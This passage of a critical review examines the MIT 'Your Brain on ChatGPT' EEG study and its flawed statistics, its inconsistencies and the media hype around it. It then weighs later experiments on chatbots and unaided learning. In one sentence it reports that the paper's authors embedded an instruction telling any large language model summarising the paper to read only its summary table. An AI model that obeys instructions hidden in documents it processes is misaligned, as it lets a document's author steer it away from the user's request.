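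Participants stayed in the same group for the first three sessions. In a fourth session, people from the ChatGPT group wrote without a tool, and people from the no-tool group wrote with ChatGPT. They chose from topics they had already written about. Only 18 people completed this session, nine from each of these two groups. The search group had no fourth session.

A strength of the study is that the researchers decided who used ChatGPT, so poor writers could not choose it more often than good ones. Most studies of satnavs could not rule out that people with a poor sense of direction had chosen to use them more.

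The abstract's phrase "over four months" makes the experiment sound longer than it was. Each person in the ChatGPT group spent about an hour in total writing three essays with it. The experiment did not control what anyone did between sessions, so some of the no-tool group may have used ChatGPT for their coursework throughout.

### What counted as a connection

Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity with a method called the dynamic direct transfer function. If the recent signal at an electrode on the back of the head helps predict the signal at one on the front, the connection from back to front gets a higher score. The method multiplies this by a second score, which measures how closely the two signals go together after allowing for all the other electrodes. This lowers the scores of pairs that go together only because of a third electrode, though it can't correct for a source that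 no electrode picks up well.

With 32 electrodes there are 992 possible connections (32 times 31, because each direction counts separately). The researchers compared groups on these connections in each frequency band and counted the significant differences. For no tool against ChatGPT, the counts in three of the bands were:

| Band | Stronger with no tool | Stronger with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 79 | 42 |
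| Delta | 78 | 31 |
| Theta | 65 | 29 |

Roughly twice as many connections were stronger in the no-tool group as were weaker. But in each of these frequency bands, about 90% of connections did not differ significantly between the groups.

The counts also don't measure how strong anyone's connectivity was, as Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in a commentary on the paper. A "significant connection" here is one that was stronger in one group than in the other. If 79 connections were slightly stronger with no tool and 42 were much stronger with ChatGPT, the two groups could have the same average connectivity.

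Kosmyna and colleagues wrote that connectivity "systematically scaled down" as people got more help. According to the commentary, however, more connections in the beta band were stronger in the ChatGPT group than in the no-tool group. The ChatGPT group also had stronger connectivity than the search group in some bands, although ChatGPT gives a writer more help than a search engine does.

Chance could account for some of the counts. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about one test in 20 gives a false positive when there is no real difference. The 992 tests in each band would then produce about 50 false positives, with about 25 connections appearing stronger with ChatGPT and 25 with no tool. The actual count was not much higher for ChatGPT (29 to 42) but was much higher for no tool (65 to 79).

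This doesn't show that the remaining differences are real. Neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same signals, so one or two people with unusual EEGs in a group of 18 could push dozens of connections over the threshold together. To check, the researchers could divide the 36 people at random into two groups, count the connections that are stronger in each group, and repeat this thousands of times. That would show how often chance alone produces a split as uneven as 79 to 42.

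Kosmyna and colleagues do report a correction for false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If they set the rate at 5 per cent and applied it to all the tests, only about six of the 121 significant results in the alpha band should be false. But Stanković and colleagues could not tell how Kosmyna's team had used the correction. The team write that they applied it "when multiple comparisons were involved", but they do not give the rate, and they compare p-values only with 0.05. They also mention a limit of 1,000 analyses without explaining how they chose them. So the expected number of false positives in the alpha band could be six or closer to 50.

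The study was also small, with 54 participants. Stanković and colleagues calculated that it needed about 159 to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That standard is demanding, and the more usual 80 per cent would require about 100 participants. But on the same assumptions, 54 give only about an even chance. That calculation is for a single test, and correcting for a thousand tests would reduce the chance further.

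Even if the differences are real, some may come from participants' hand and eye movements. The no-tool group had to type their essays, while the ChatGPT group was mostly copying and pasting by the third session. Blinks and eye movements particularly affect the delta band, where the ratio between the two counts was largest. Researchers try to remove these signals, but some usually remain.

### From brain waves to working memory

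Kosmyna and colleagues linked the theta frequency band to "working memory load" and the alpha band to "creative ideation". On this reading, the no-tool group's stronger theta connections meant they were holding more in mind, and their stronger alpha connections meant they were producing more ideas of their own.

That is probably true of people who write an essay without help, but it is obvious from the task. Inferring it from the EEG is a reverse inference, made without an estimate of how selective these signals are. Stanković and colleagues suggest that weaker theta and alpha connectivity could instead reflect shifts of attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation.

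The interpretation of alpha is especially odd given the argument about television. Critics of television took strong alpha waves as a sign of an idle mind, but in the ChatGPT study weak alpha connectivity counted as a bad sign. Strength and connectivity are different measurements, since alpha can be strong at two electrodes without any relation between them. But the study's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, lists as a limitation that the researchers did not analyse the strength of the bands. That analysis would have been useful, because changes in the strength of theta and alpha are the better-established EEG signs of mental effort.

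The researchers also interpreted weak connectivity in two different ways. According to the summary table in Kosmyna and colleagues, the ChatGPT group's connectivity rose in the second session and was lower in the third. In the table, the researchers attributed the lower connectivity to a familiar setup and called it "consistent with a neural efficiency adaptation". They explained the search group's lower connectivity in the third session the same way. But when former ChatGPT users wrote without a tool and had weaker connectivity than the no-tool group had reached with practice, the researchers called it under-engagement.

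Either interpretation could be right, but we can't tell which from connectivity alone. Carr and Lehrer disagreed in the same way over the scans of people searching the web. Kosmyna seems to accept this, since she says in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad.

The changes between sessions also do little to support the word "accumulation" in the paper's title. An accumulating debt should have lowered the ChatGPT group's connectivity with each essay, but connectivity rose and then fell, and the researchers attributed the fall to people getting used to the task.

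### Quoting an essay from ChatGPT

The most striking result came from the interviews rather than the EEG. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a single sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two people in each of the other groups. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small study.

The ChatGPT group's trouble quoting from their essays doesn't show that ChatGPT had weakened anyone's memory. People remember sentences better when they have composed them, and many in the ChatGPT group had not. ChatGPT's sentences may also have been harder to memorise, since Stanković and colleagues suggest they may be more complex. Participants had no reason to expect the question until the second session, and the summary table mentions a reduced ability to quote only for the first.

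The search group did no worse at quoting than the no-tool group (p = 1). Stanković and colleagues argue that this counts against the idea of cognitive debt. If handing work over to a tool creates a debt, the search group should have had at least a small one. The result makes more sense if quoting depends on who wrote the sentences, because people who look up facts on Google still write the essay themselves.

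Quoting is also a strange test of an essay writer, because most people who write a good essay could explain its argument an hour later, but few could recite it. According to the commentary, the researchers asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test of how much they had thought, but did not report the answers.

The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays, and the no-tool group felt the most. Kosmyna and colleagues took this as a sign of a diminished sense of "cognitive agency". But as Stanković and colleagues point out, the interviewers had asked about authorship, so the answers may just be accurate reports of how much of the essay each person had written.

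The abstract also reports that the ChatGPT group underperformed at a "linguistic" level, which mostly means that their essays resembled each other. By the third session, the essays were not significantly different from what ChatGPT writes by default on the same topic. Teachers have good reason to object to this. But the search group's essays on philanthropy also kept returning to one subject, homelessness, probably because of what the search engine had shown the writers. Similar essays are evidence of where the words came from, but they don't show that the writers had become less able to write.

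### When the groups swapped tools

Only the fourth session could show whether ChatGPT had an effect that lasted after people stopped using it. The nine former ChatGPT users, now writing without a tool, had weaker alpha and beta connectivity than the no-tool group had shown at its peak in the second or third session. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that the former ChatGPT users were under-engaged.

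This compares people writing without help for the first time in the experiment with people who had already practised it. According to the summary table, the former ChatGPT users' connectivity "remained above" that of the no-tool group in its first session, when that group was also new to the task. Cognitive debt would predict weaker connectivity in the former ChatGPT users.

That comparison isn't quite fair either. By the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users were used to the headset and were writing on a familiar topic, which could have affected their EEGs in either direction. Stanković and colleagues recommend adding groups who return to a familiar topic with the same tool as before. Without them, the study can't separate the effect of changing tools from the effect of writing on the same topic twice. Half of the 36 people from the ChatGPT and no-tool groups also missed this session,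 and those who came back may not have been typical.

The best evidence for a lasting effect again comes from quoting. Seven of the nine former ChatGPT users could not quote from their essay, although this time they had written it themselves. Only one of the nine who had switched to ChatGPT failed. If the two groups were equally good at quoting, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

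But participants from the no-tool group had already worked out an essay on the topic in their own words, and might have remembered parts of it. Many of the former ChatGPT users had let ChatGPT do that work, so they had less to remember. They may have failed to learn something without losing the ability to learn it. To check whether they had lost that ability, the researchers could have given both groups a new topic and no tool.

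The paper is also inconsistent about this result. Stanković and colleagues found that one passage reports that the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately, while the discussion reports the opposite. The summary table lists "high memory recall" for both groups. The commentary lists other discrepancies, such as a chart that includes a group switching from no tool to a search engine, although the study had no such group. The paper also states that 55 people completed the experiment, but analyses 54 without explaining the difference.

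The marks for the essays give no sign of harm. Both the teachers and the AI program gave high marks to the essays that former ChatGPT users wrote without help. These essays reused phrases from the earlier ChatGPT sessions, so their writers had apparently learned at least some phrases from it. Nine essays on familiar topics can't prove that ChatGPT doesn't harm people's writing, but they are the study's closest thing to a test of unaided performance. Their marks don't fit the paper's conclusion that the ChatGPT group did worse "at all levels: neural, linguistic, scoring". A shorter abstract on the preprint server has "behavioral" in place of "scoring".

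### The words journalists should avoid

The researchers acknowledge many of the study's limits on their website. Participants came from a few neighbouring universities and used only one chatbot, and essay writing may not be typical of other tasks. The analysis also did not separate stages such as coming up with ideas and writing them down. The researchers ask readers to treat the conclusions as preliminary.

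Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, also try to restrain the press. They answer "No!" when asked whether chatbots are making people dumber, and they ask journalists to avoid phrases such as "brain rot", "harm", "damage" and "terrifying findings". They object to "brain scans" too, which is fair, since EEG doesn't produce an image of the brain.

The researchers say they "did not use this vocabulary in the paper". But the paper's title refers to the "accumulation of cognitive debt", one of its headings is "Cognitive 'Deficiency'", and in the abstract they warn of "a likely decrease in learning skills", which readers could reasonably consider a harm. The website's version of the abstract is better because it calls the study preliminary and recommends exploring "any potential changes in learning skills". The researchers had not tested anyone's learning skills before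 and after using ChatGPT, so they could not know whether a decrease was likely.

Kosmyna and Hauptmann say in the FAQ that they released the paper before peer review to get wider feedback faster, because chatbots were spreading quickly. Kosmyna told Time that she also released it early because she was afraid some policymaker would decide within six to eight months, "let's do GPT kindergarten". She said that developing brains were at the highest risk. She may be right to worry about kindergartens, since small children have not yet learned the skills that a chatbot would replace. But the youngest person in her study was 18, so it contains no evidence about children.

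In mid-2025, the researchers expected peer review to take between four months and two years. No journal version or reply to Stanković and colleagues seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A Chinese preprint index dates its entry for the paper to 31 December 2025, which may mean that the researchers revised the paper.

The FAQ did not have much effect on headlines. In 2025 the technology magazine Computing ran *ChatGPT is making you dumber*. The headline *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025) referred to critical thinking, which the study had not tested. More than a year later, the headline of *Scientists Scanned ChatGPT Users' Brains In A Groundbreaking Study* (Betts, 2026) also included "The Results Are Horrifying". On 2 December 2026 a French technology site published *Cette étude du MIT est accablante* (Coirault, 2026). Its full headline says, in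 French, that the MIT study is damning and that ChatGPT is making us stupid.

Some accounts added findings that were not in the study. Machajewski (2026), in *Why MIT’s Brain Scans Should Change How You Grade*, wrote that after four months the ChatGPT users did worse on "subsequent cognitive tests" and could not recognise sentences from essays they had submitted weeks earlier. The study included no such tests. Machajewski overstated the results despite rejecting the usual lesson of the study and arguing against banning AI from classrooms.

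Kosmyna and Hauptmann complained that many people in the media had used chatbots to summarise the paper. They had anticipated this and put an instruction near the front of the 206-page paper, above the summary table, telling any large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) to read only the table. But chatbots did not cause all the problems with the coverage. MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage*, a post from Kosmyna's own institution, describes the core finding as "overreliance on AI may reduce functional brain connectivity and memory recall". The study did not compare too much reliance with a sensible amount, and nobody has established how much connectivity a person needs to write an essay.

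### How "cognitive debt" spread

The debt metaphor came from software. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces it to Ward Cunningham, a programmer who in 1992 compared releasing immature code to going into debt. The team saves time at first, but the unfinished parts later slow everything down.

Kosmyna and colleagues applied the idea to thinking, where avoiding effort now would reduce people's ability later. Calling this a debt presupposes the result that the study needed to show. Programmers can point to the bugs in bad code they have released, but to show a cognitive debt, researchers would have to find that people who had used ChatGPT more were later worse at something without it. Everyone in the study's ChatGPT group wrote the same number of essays with it, so the researchers could not tell whether more use led to a greater loss.

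Other researchers have since used "cognitive debt" for different things. *The Comprehension Gap* describes a survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri and colleagues, who propose a cycle in which delegating work weakens people's ability to do it alone, which makes them delegate more. Storey uses the phrase for a team's loss of shared understanding of its own software. That can happen even if no programmer's thinking is impaired, for instance when nobody on the team has read the code that an AI wrote. This loss is also much easier to check for, by asking the team to explain or repair the code.

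Loose use of the phrase "cognitive debt" can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on programming with AI, defines it as a measurable erosion of "recall, comprehension, and ownership" that accumulates when an AI does a person's work, and cites the essay study as having demonstrated this experimentally. The study measured quoting and ownership but reported no test of comprehension.

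*Prober.ai* (2026), which presents a tool for teaching argumentative writing, goes further and describes the study as the first neuroimaging evidence that cognitive debt accumulates. It also reports that the effect persisted even when participants were told to use the AI as a "thinking partner" instead of a ghostwriter, but the study had no such condition. The error matters because such a result would mean that careful use of a chatbot doesn't help.

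## Later studies of chatbot users: brain measures and unaided performance

The MIT essay study could not show that anyone had become worse at writing or thinking. Researchers have since measured the brains of more chatbot users, with mixed results. Others have skipped brain measures and tested how well people perform alone after a chatbot they were using is taken away. Those tests give better reasons to worry about chatbots, but they also give some reasons not to worry.

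### Brain scans of 222 students

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain*, used structural MRI to scan 222 students in China who had all used a chatbot in the previous month. Their average age was 21. The students reported how often they used chatbots in general, and how much they used them for work and study and for emotional support, such as confiding in a chatbot or treating it as a friend.

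Students who used chatbots more often in general had more grey matter in two regions, one near the front of the brain and a visual region at the back. They also had slightly higher grades (a correlation of 0.17), so a student who used chatbots more than average had about a 55 per cent chance of having above-average grades. Students who used chatbots more for emotional support had less grey matter in part of the temporal lobe and in the amygdala, and reported more depression (a correlation of 0.19).

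Wang and colleagues scanned each student only once, so their results do not show that using chatbots enlarges the brain or that using them for companionship shrinks it. They themselves suggest that students whose brains already differed may have been keener to use chatbots, and that distress may lead people to seek emotional support from chatbots. Yet the researchers also describe "volumetric increases" and write that AI tools exert "distinct effects" depending on how people use them.

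The grades are also inconclusive, because students may have done some of the graded work with a chatbot. The extra grey matter is inconclusive too, because Wang's team treated it as a good sign, while Takeuchi's team treated it as a bad sign in young television viewers.

The contrast between helpful and emotional uses is also weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract links use for work and study to larger brain regions, but the results section reports no significant link between that use and the volume of any region. Social anxiety correlated almost as strongly with use for work and study (0.14) as with use for emotional support (0.15).

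Wang and colleagues also found that students who spent more time per day with chatbots had more grey matter in the same frontal region, and took this as a sign that exposure matters. But they had chosen that region because it was larger in frequent users, who presumably also spend more time with chatbots, so this is hardly separate evidence.

The paper's statistics imply a correlation of about 0.34 at the strongest point in the frontal region. That is roughly twice the largest correlations usually found in studies of thousands of people, so with only 222 students the true link is probably much weaker.

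### Brain activity with and without AI

In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), Burelli, Calefato and colleagues gave 60 computer science students in Italy and Denmark two 20-minute programming tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without, in random order. They preregistered the study and recorded EEG, eye movements and, at the Italian site, heart rate and sweating. Their main EEG measure was the ratio of theta to alpha power, which tends to rise with mental effort.

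This ratio was lower with ChatGPT only during the first task, and students blinked more with ChatGPT only during the second. Those are the only differences between working with and without AI that the abstract reports, out of ten bodily measures the researchers had chosen. Burelli and colleagues interpret both as signs of reduced mental engagement. That is plausible, since ChatGPT was doing some of the programming, but it is no more worrying than a shopkeeper making less mental effort when using a calculator.

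Khurana and Liew (2026), in *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes*, tested 48 pupils aged 14 to 18 in Texas. They instructed ChatGPT to act as a tutor that gave hints, a collaborator, or a solver that supplied the answer. No EEG band differed significantly between these modes (p above 0.29), and the EEG didn't differ significantly between work with and without AI either.

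People watching the pupils did see differences in their behaviour. When ChatGPT acted as a solver, pupils turned to it sooner and paused less while working. When it acted as a tutor, they fidgeted and sighed more. The EEG detected no difference, but this is weak evidence that the brain responds in the same way to all three, because the pupils wore a consumer headband that recorded from only two places on the forehead.

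Khurana and Liew also describe nonsignificant patterns, including a rise in theta when ChatGPT supplied the answers, which they say would be consistent with cognitive offloading. Burelli and colleagues had predicted weaker theta when people handed work over to an AI. If both stronger and weaker theta can count as evidence of offloading, theta is not much use for detecting it.

A randomised trial with dental students, *Effects of Generative AI–Supported Virtual Reality Dental Skill Training on Learning Performance*, used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the skull to track blood oxygen. Students who trained with AI support had more activity than the comparison group in all four brain areas measured. The extra activity could mean that the students were more absorbed in the training or found it harder.

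### Fractions after the chatbot has gone

An unaided test is much easier to interpret than a brain measure, because a wrong answer is clearly worse than a right one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with a total of 1,222 adults in the United States.

In the first experiment, people were given 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant for the first 12. The assistant already had the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The second experiment was similar, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

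| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved by comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Second fractions experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large because of how the researchers excluded people. To remove those who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more people who were bad at fractions remained in the AI group.

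Liu and colleagues recognised the problem, and in the second experiment they decided whom to exclude using a short test given before anyone had access to AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant.

Because these experiments randomly assigned who got the assistant, they show that using it made people do worse afterwards at something many people need to do. No brain measurement of chatbot users has shown this. Wang's scans could not separate the effects of chatbots from differences between the people who use them, and the EEG studies did not show that anyone had become less capable.

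It is less clear whether people had become less able to solve the problems or less willing, a distinction Chabris and Simons made about the internet in 2010. In the first and third experiments, people who had used the assistant skipped significantly more problems. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, and someone who has just received a dozen answers may not feel like working out the next one. Paying people for correct answers would help to show whether they could still solve the problems.

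A lack of practice could also explain much of the gap. The comparison group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. People who copied answers missed that practice but may not have lost any skill.

In the second experiment, the way people said they had used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the comparison group's 77 per cent. People had chosen for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results do not show that hints are harmless.

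The 37 people who said they had not used the assistant solved 89 per cent of the final problems, far more than the comparison group, although neither group had used any help. An assistant they ignored is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more capable or more determined from the start, even though the groups' scores on the earlier short test did not differ significantly. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

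### Learning to program with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to write two short programs with or without an AI assistant. The programs used Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of the programmers had worked with before. Straight afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. (The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 per cent, but describes it as 17 per cent.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some of its members spent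 a long time writing questions to the assistant.

Some people in the AI group learned about as much as those without AI. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, while four who let the AI write everything averaged 39 per cent. These groups were tiny, and again people chose how to use the AI.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping the no-AI group from using AI. In their first pilot, 35 per cent of that group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in a second pilot with stricter instructions. They then recruited through another platform and checked screen recordings.

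This could be a problem for the fractions experiments too. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other AI, but anyone working online could have ignored the request. If some of the comparison group used a chatbot throughout, they would still have had its help on the final problems, making the harm look larger than it was. Still, people who earned nothing extra for correct answers had little reason to cheat.

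*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* reports an experiment in which 35 participants, including students and professional programmers, each wrote one short piece of code by hand and another with a chatbot. They then looked for errors that the researchers had planted in both pieces and in a third piece that was new to them. They found 88.5 per cent of the errors in the code they had written by hand, 80 per cent in the code they had written with the chatbot, and 67 per cent in the unfamiliar code.

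Participants understood code from a chatbot less well than their own, but better than a stranger's. The experiment also allows a rough check on the idea of a debt. On this small task, using the chatbot saved about ten minutes of writing and added only about 30 seconds to the search for errors, although participants also missed more errors. Some participants expected the difference in understanding to grow with larger programs.

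The Trio quiz measured what people had learned about a new tool, and the search for errors measured how well they knew a particular piece of code. A low score on either is like not knowing a route after following a satnav, and doesn't mean the person has become a worse programmer.

### Evidence without random assignment

Much of the research on AI and learning can't establish cause and effect. A November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University drew on a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education. Only 52 of these, about 3 per cent, met the review's standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Many of the others are descriptive studies or reviews, but some are weak experiments. Of the 868 newest papers, 201 reported randomised trials or similar designs, and only 32 of those passed the screening.

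Observational results can easily mislead, as a comparison of homework with exams shows. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the paper rightly does not attribute the gap to AI. A similar gap may well have existed before ChatGPT.

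A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues addresses a more serious worry, that people could lose a skill they already have. It looked at endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Those who get used to AI pointing out suspicious growths might detect fewer when they work without it, which could harm patients.

However, the study was observational, and Liu and colleagues class it as correlational evidence. If detection rates fall after a hospital introduces AI, the cause could also be a change in the patients or a heavier workload. A fairer test would be to introduce AI at hospitals in a random order and keep measuring how well the doctors do without it.

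A study of an online maths platform by Rismanchian and colleagues has a better comparison, although students were not randomly assigned to use AI. It covered 3.2 million interactions over ten years, according to Alam (2026) in *PAUSE*. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising text problems, which were easier to paste into a chatbot, than problems with graphs. Walker and colleagues report that students also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems in supervised tests.

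A general decline in effort or teaching is a less likely explanation, because it should have affected both kinds of problem. But the researchers only inferred ChatGPT use, based on which problems the students spent less time on. If the inference is right, this is some of the best evidence that chatbots have affected learning outside short experiments.

### Hints, answers and explanations

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a randomised trial that tested whether a different kind of chatbot could prevent the harm. High school students in Turkey practised maths with ordinary GPT-4, with a tutor version of it, or without AI. The tutor version used guidance from teachers, gave hints and withheld answers. Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more problems during practice, but once they lost access to it, they did worse than students who had practised without AI. The tutor version reduced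 this harm.

This is better evidence for hints than the comparison within Liu's experiment, because the researchers decided which students got the tutor. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, an earlier review from March 2026, drew on 20 studies, including Bastani's, and found that AI often improves students' performance while they have it, but the gains can weaken or disappear when students are tested without it.

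In a newer experiment by Cao and colleagues, described in the November review, 199 American college students practised with AI feedback. Those who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first had to work through encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues point out that the hints in this experiment came from the AI, whereas Bastani's tutor relied on guidance from teachers. The explanations may have taught more because they were clear and the hints were poor.

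Making people try a problem before consulting the AI doesn't reliably help either. The November review describes an American study in which this made no significant difference to learning. In a Spanish study, university students whose access to AI depended on how well they were doing scored higher in reading than students with unlimited access, but no higher than students without AI.

Guidance may help more with programming. Burelli and colleagues describe a study by Sankaranarayanan in which 77 per cent of people who had used AI without restrictions later failed to maintain their code without it, compared with 39 per cent of those who had used AI with structured guidance.

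In some experiments, students who had used AI did better without it than students who hadn't used it. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates learn an unfamiliar technical topic with either AI or traditional resources, and the AI group scored higher on a test without AI. Alam describes another experiment, by Makransky and colleagues, in which a chatbot asked students to connect ideas and explain their reasoning. These students did better in an assessment than students who were taught traditionally.

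Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use has consistent effects. This seems right, but it is partly a guess about why the studies disagree, since they also differ in students, subjects and tools. The review also cites the MIT essay study as one in which students did worse without AI. That is doubtful, because former ChatGPT users got high marks for the essays they wrote without help.

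### Tests several days later

Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and *The Comprehension Gap* all report tests given in the same session in which people had used AI. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the harm lasts even a few hours. People who did badly because they were annoyed at losing the assistant might recover by the next morning, but people who had missed a chance to learn something would still not know it a month later unless they learned it in the meantime.

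Only a few experiments have tested people after a delay, and their results are mixed. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the AI group still knew more after a week. Heldreth and colleagues gave 58 American high school students either an interactive AI version of a textbook chapter or an ordinary digital one, and those with the AI version did better immediately and three to seven days later. A larger school study by Oreopoulos and colleagues found no significant overall benefit on a delayed test.

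Other delayed tests suggest harm. Gardella and colleagues had 22 programmers work with either an AI assistant or a human partner, then repeat the tasks alone about a week later. Performance fell more in the AI group, though with so few people the result could easily change in a larger study. Barcaui found that Brazilian undergraduates who had used ChatGPT to prepare a presentation did worse on a later surprise test of the concepts. Liu and colleagues describe this as a lasting loss.

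These delayed tests mostly measured how well students remembered material they had studied with AI, or how well they could repeat tasks they had done with it. The tests do not show whether using AI had made the students worse at learning something new without it.

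## Which claims held up, and what the failures had in common

Nobody has yet shown that chatbots leave people less able to learn new things, nor was a lasting loss of that kind ever established for television, web search, phones or satnavs. The table rates each claim on the four steps. "Supported" means there is good evidence for the step. "Contested" means the evidence is mixed or has another plausible explanation. "Unsupported" means there is no good evidence for the step, though it may still be true.

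| Claim | Real difference | Caused by the medium | Outlasts use | Worsens an ability people need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans show love for the iPhone | Contested: 16 people, no comparison sound | Contested: any ringing might do it | Unsupported: not tested | Unsupported: not tested |
| Television makes the brain passive | Unsupported: one person | Contested: perhaps eye movements | Unsupported: not tested | Unsupported: not tested |
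| Early television harms attention | Contested: small, depends on the analysis | Contested: families differ | Contested: may reflect recent viewing | Contested: worse ratings, but later test scores no lower |
| Television alters children's grey matter | Contested: inconsistent between scans | Unsupported: heavy viewers may differ anyway | Unsupported: not tested | Contested: lower verbal IQ, but not overall IQ |
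| Web searching overloads or rewires the brain | Contested: small groups | Contested: weak or missing comparison groups | Unsupported: no scans after a break | Unsupported: no loss shown |
| Digital technology causes dementia | Unsupported: users had less impairment | Unsupported: no harm found | Unsupported: no harm found | Unsupported: users declined more slowly |
| Search engines weaken memory | Supported: people forget more of what they save, if they trust the computer | Supported: researchers controlled what people expected | Unsupported: people remember more when they expect no file | Unsupported: no sign that memory itself is weaker |
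| A nearby phone drains attention | Contested: average effect close to zero | Contested: random assignment, but perhaps no effect | Unsupported: owners did well with the phone elsewhere | Contested: perhaps working memory, slightly |
| Mobile internet weakens concentration | Supported: both groups improved when it was off | Contested: people may have tried harder | Unsupported: attention improved within two weeks | Contested: small change on one test |
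| Media multitasking shrinks grey matter | Contested: little evidence | Unsupported: brains may have differed first | Unsupported: not tested | Unsupported: less grey matter need not mean less ability |
| Screens harm children's brains | Contested: tiny links in large studies | Unsupported: nobody changed the children's screen time | Unsupported: not tested | Unsupported: scans barely predict ability |
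| Checking social media alters teenagers' brains | Contested: one study of 169 pupils | Unsupported: brains differed from the start | Unsupported: not tested | Unsupported: no harm shown |
| Satnavs shrink the hippocampus | Unsupported: no shrinkage found | Unsupported: no shrinkage found | Unsupported: no shrinkage found | Unsupported: size barely predicts navigation |
| Satnavs weaken navigation | Contested: weak links, mixed experiments | Contested: people who get lost use them more | Contested: 13 drivers | Contested: less knowledge of routes, not clearly less skill |
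| Writing with ChatGPT builds up cognitive debt | Contested: 54 people, unclear statistics | Contested: typing and copying differ | Contested: former users had less practice | Unsupported: good marks without ChatGPT |
| Chatbots change the brain's structure | Contested: 222 students, probably exaggerated | Unsupported: brains may have differed first | Unsupported: not tested | Unsupported: no loss shown |
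| Chatbots weaken unaided performance | Supported: several experiments | Supported: random assignment | Contested: few delayed tests, mixed results | Contested: may only be missed practice |

No claim has support at all four steps. All five "supported" marks belong to claims based on tests of memory, attention or problem-solving, and none to claims based on brain measurements. A more generous judge might accept, for instance, that practice changed how novices' brains handled a web search, but that claim would still have no support in the last two columns.

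### Faults that keep coming back

Some of the most famous results came from small samples. Krugman recorded one woman, Lindstrom scanned 16 people and the UCLA team compared two groups of 12. The evidence that satnav users' navigation declines over time came from 13 drivers, and the best-known result about preschoolers' white matter came from 47 children. Only 18 people took part in the essay study's crucial last session. A small study can be right, but when it finds a large difference, part of that difference is usually due to chance.

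Many studies compared users with non-users, or heavy users with light ones. This fault affects the first scans of web searchers and the research on multitasking, children's screen time, satnav habits and frequent chatbot use. It can also make a technology look good, as it may have done in the dementia research.

Critics also described temporary states as lasting ones. As far as anyone knows, the secretary's slow brain waves ended when the commercials did. The volunteers in the Soho study stopped tracking side streets only while someone was telling them which button to press. Most of the essay study's evidence of weak connectivity came from sessions in which ChatGPT was doing much of the writing. Any effect of having a phone on the desk occurs while the phone is there.

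Finally, critics treated opposite effects as harm. They said television made the brain do too little and the web made it do too much. They took extra grey matter as a bad sign in young television viewers, and a thinner cortex as a bad sign in children with tablets. If researchers compare two groups on 20 unrelated brain measures, they have about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one significant difference even if the technology has no effect. Critics can then interpret that difference as damage whether it is an increase or a decrease.

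### What survived

The findings that held up are narrower, and researchers can check them without brain scans. People remember less of what they trust a computer to save. They may learn less about a route when they follow directions. After getting answers from a chatbot, they tend to do worse on the same kind of problem without it, though a tutor that withholds answers can reduce the harm. Most of these effects depend on how people use the tool, so it isn't very useful to ask whether the tool as a whole is bad for them.

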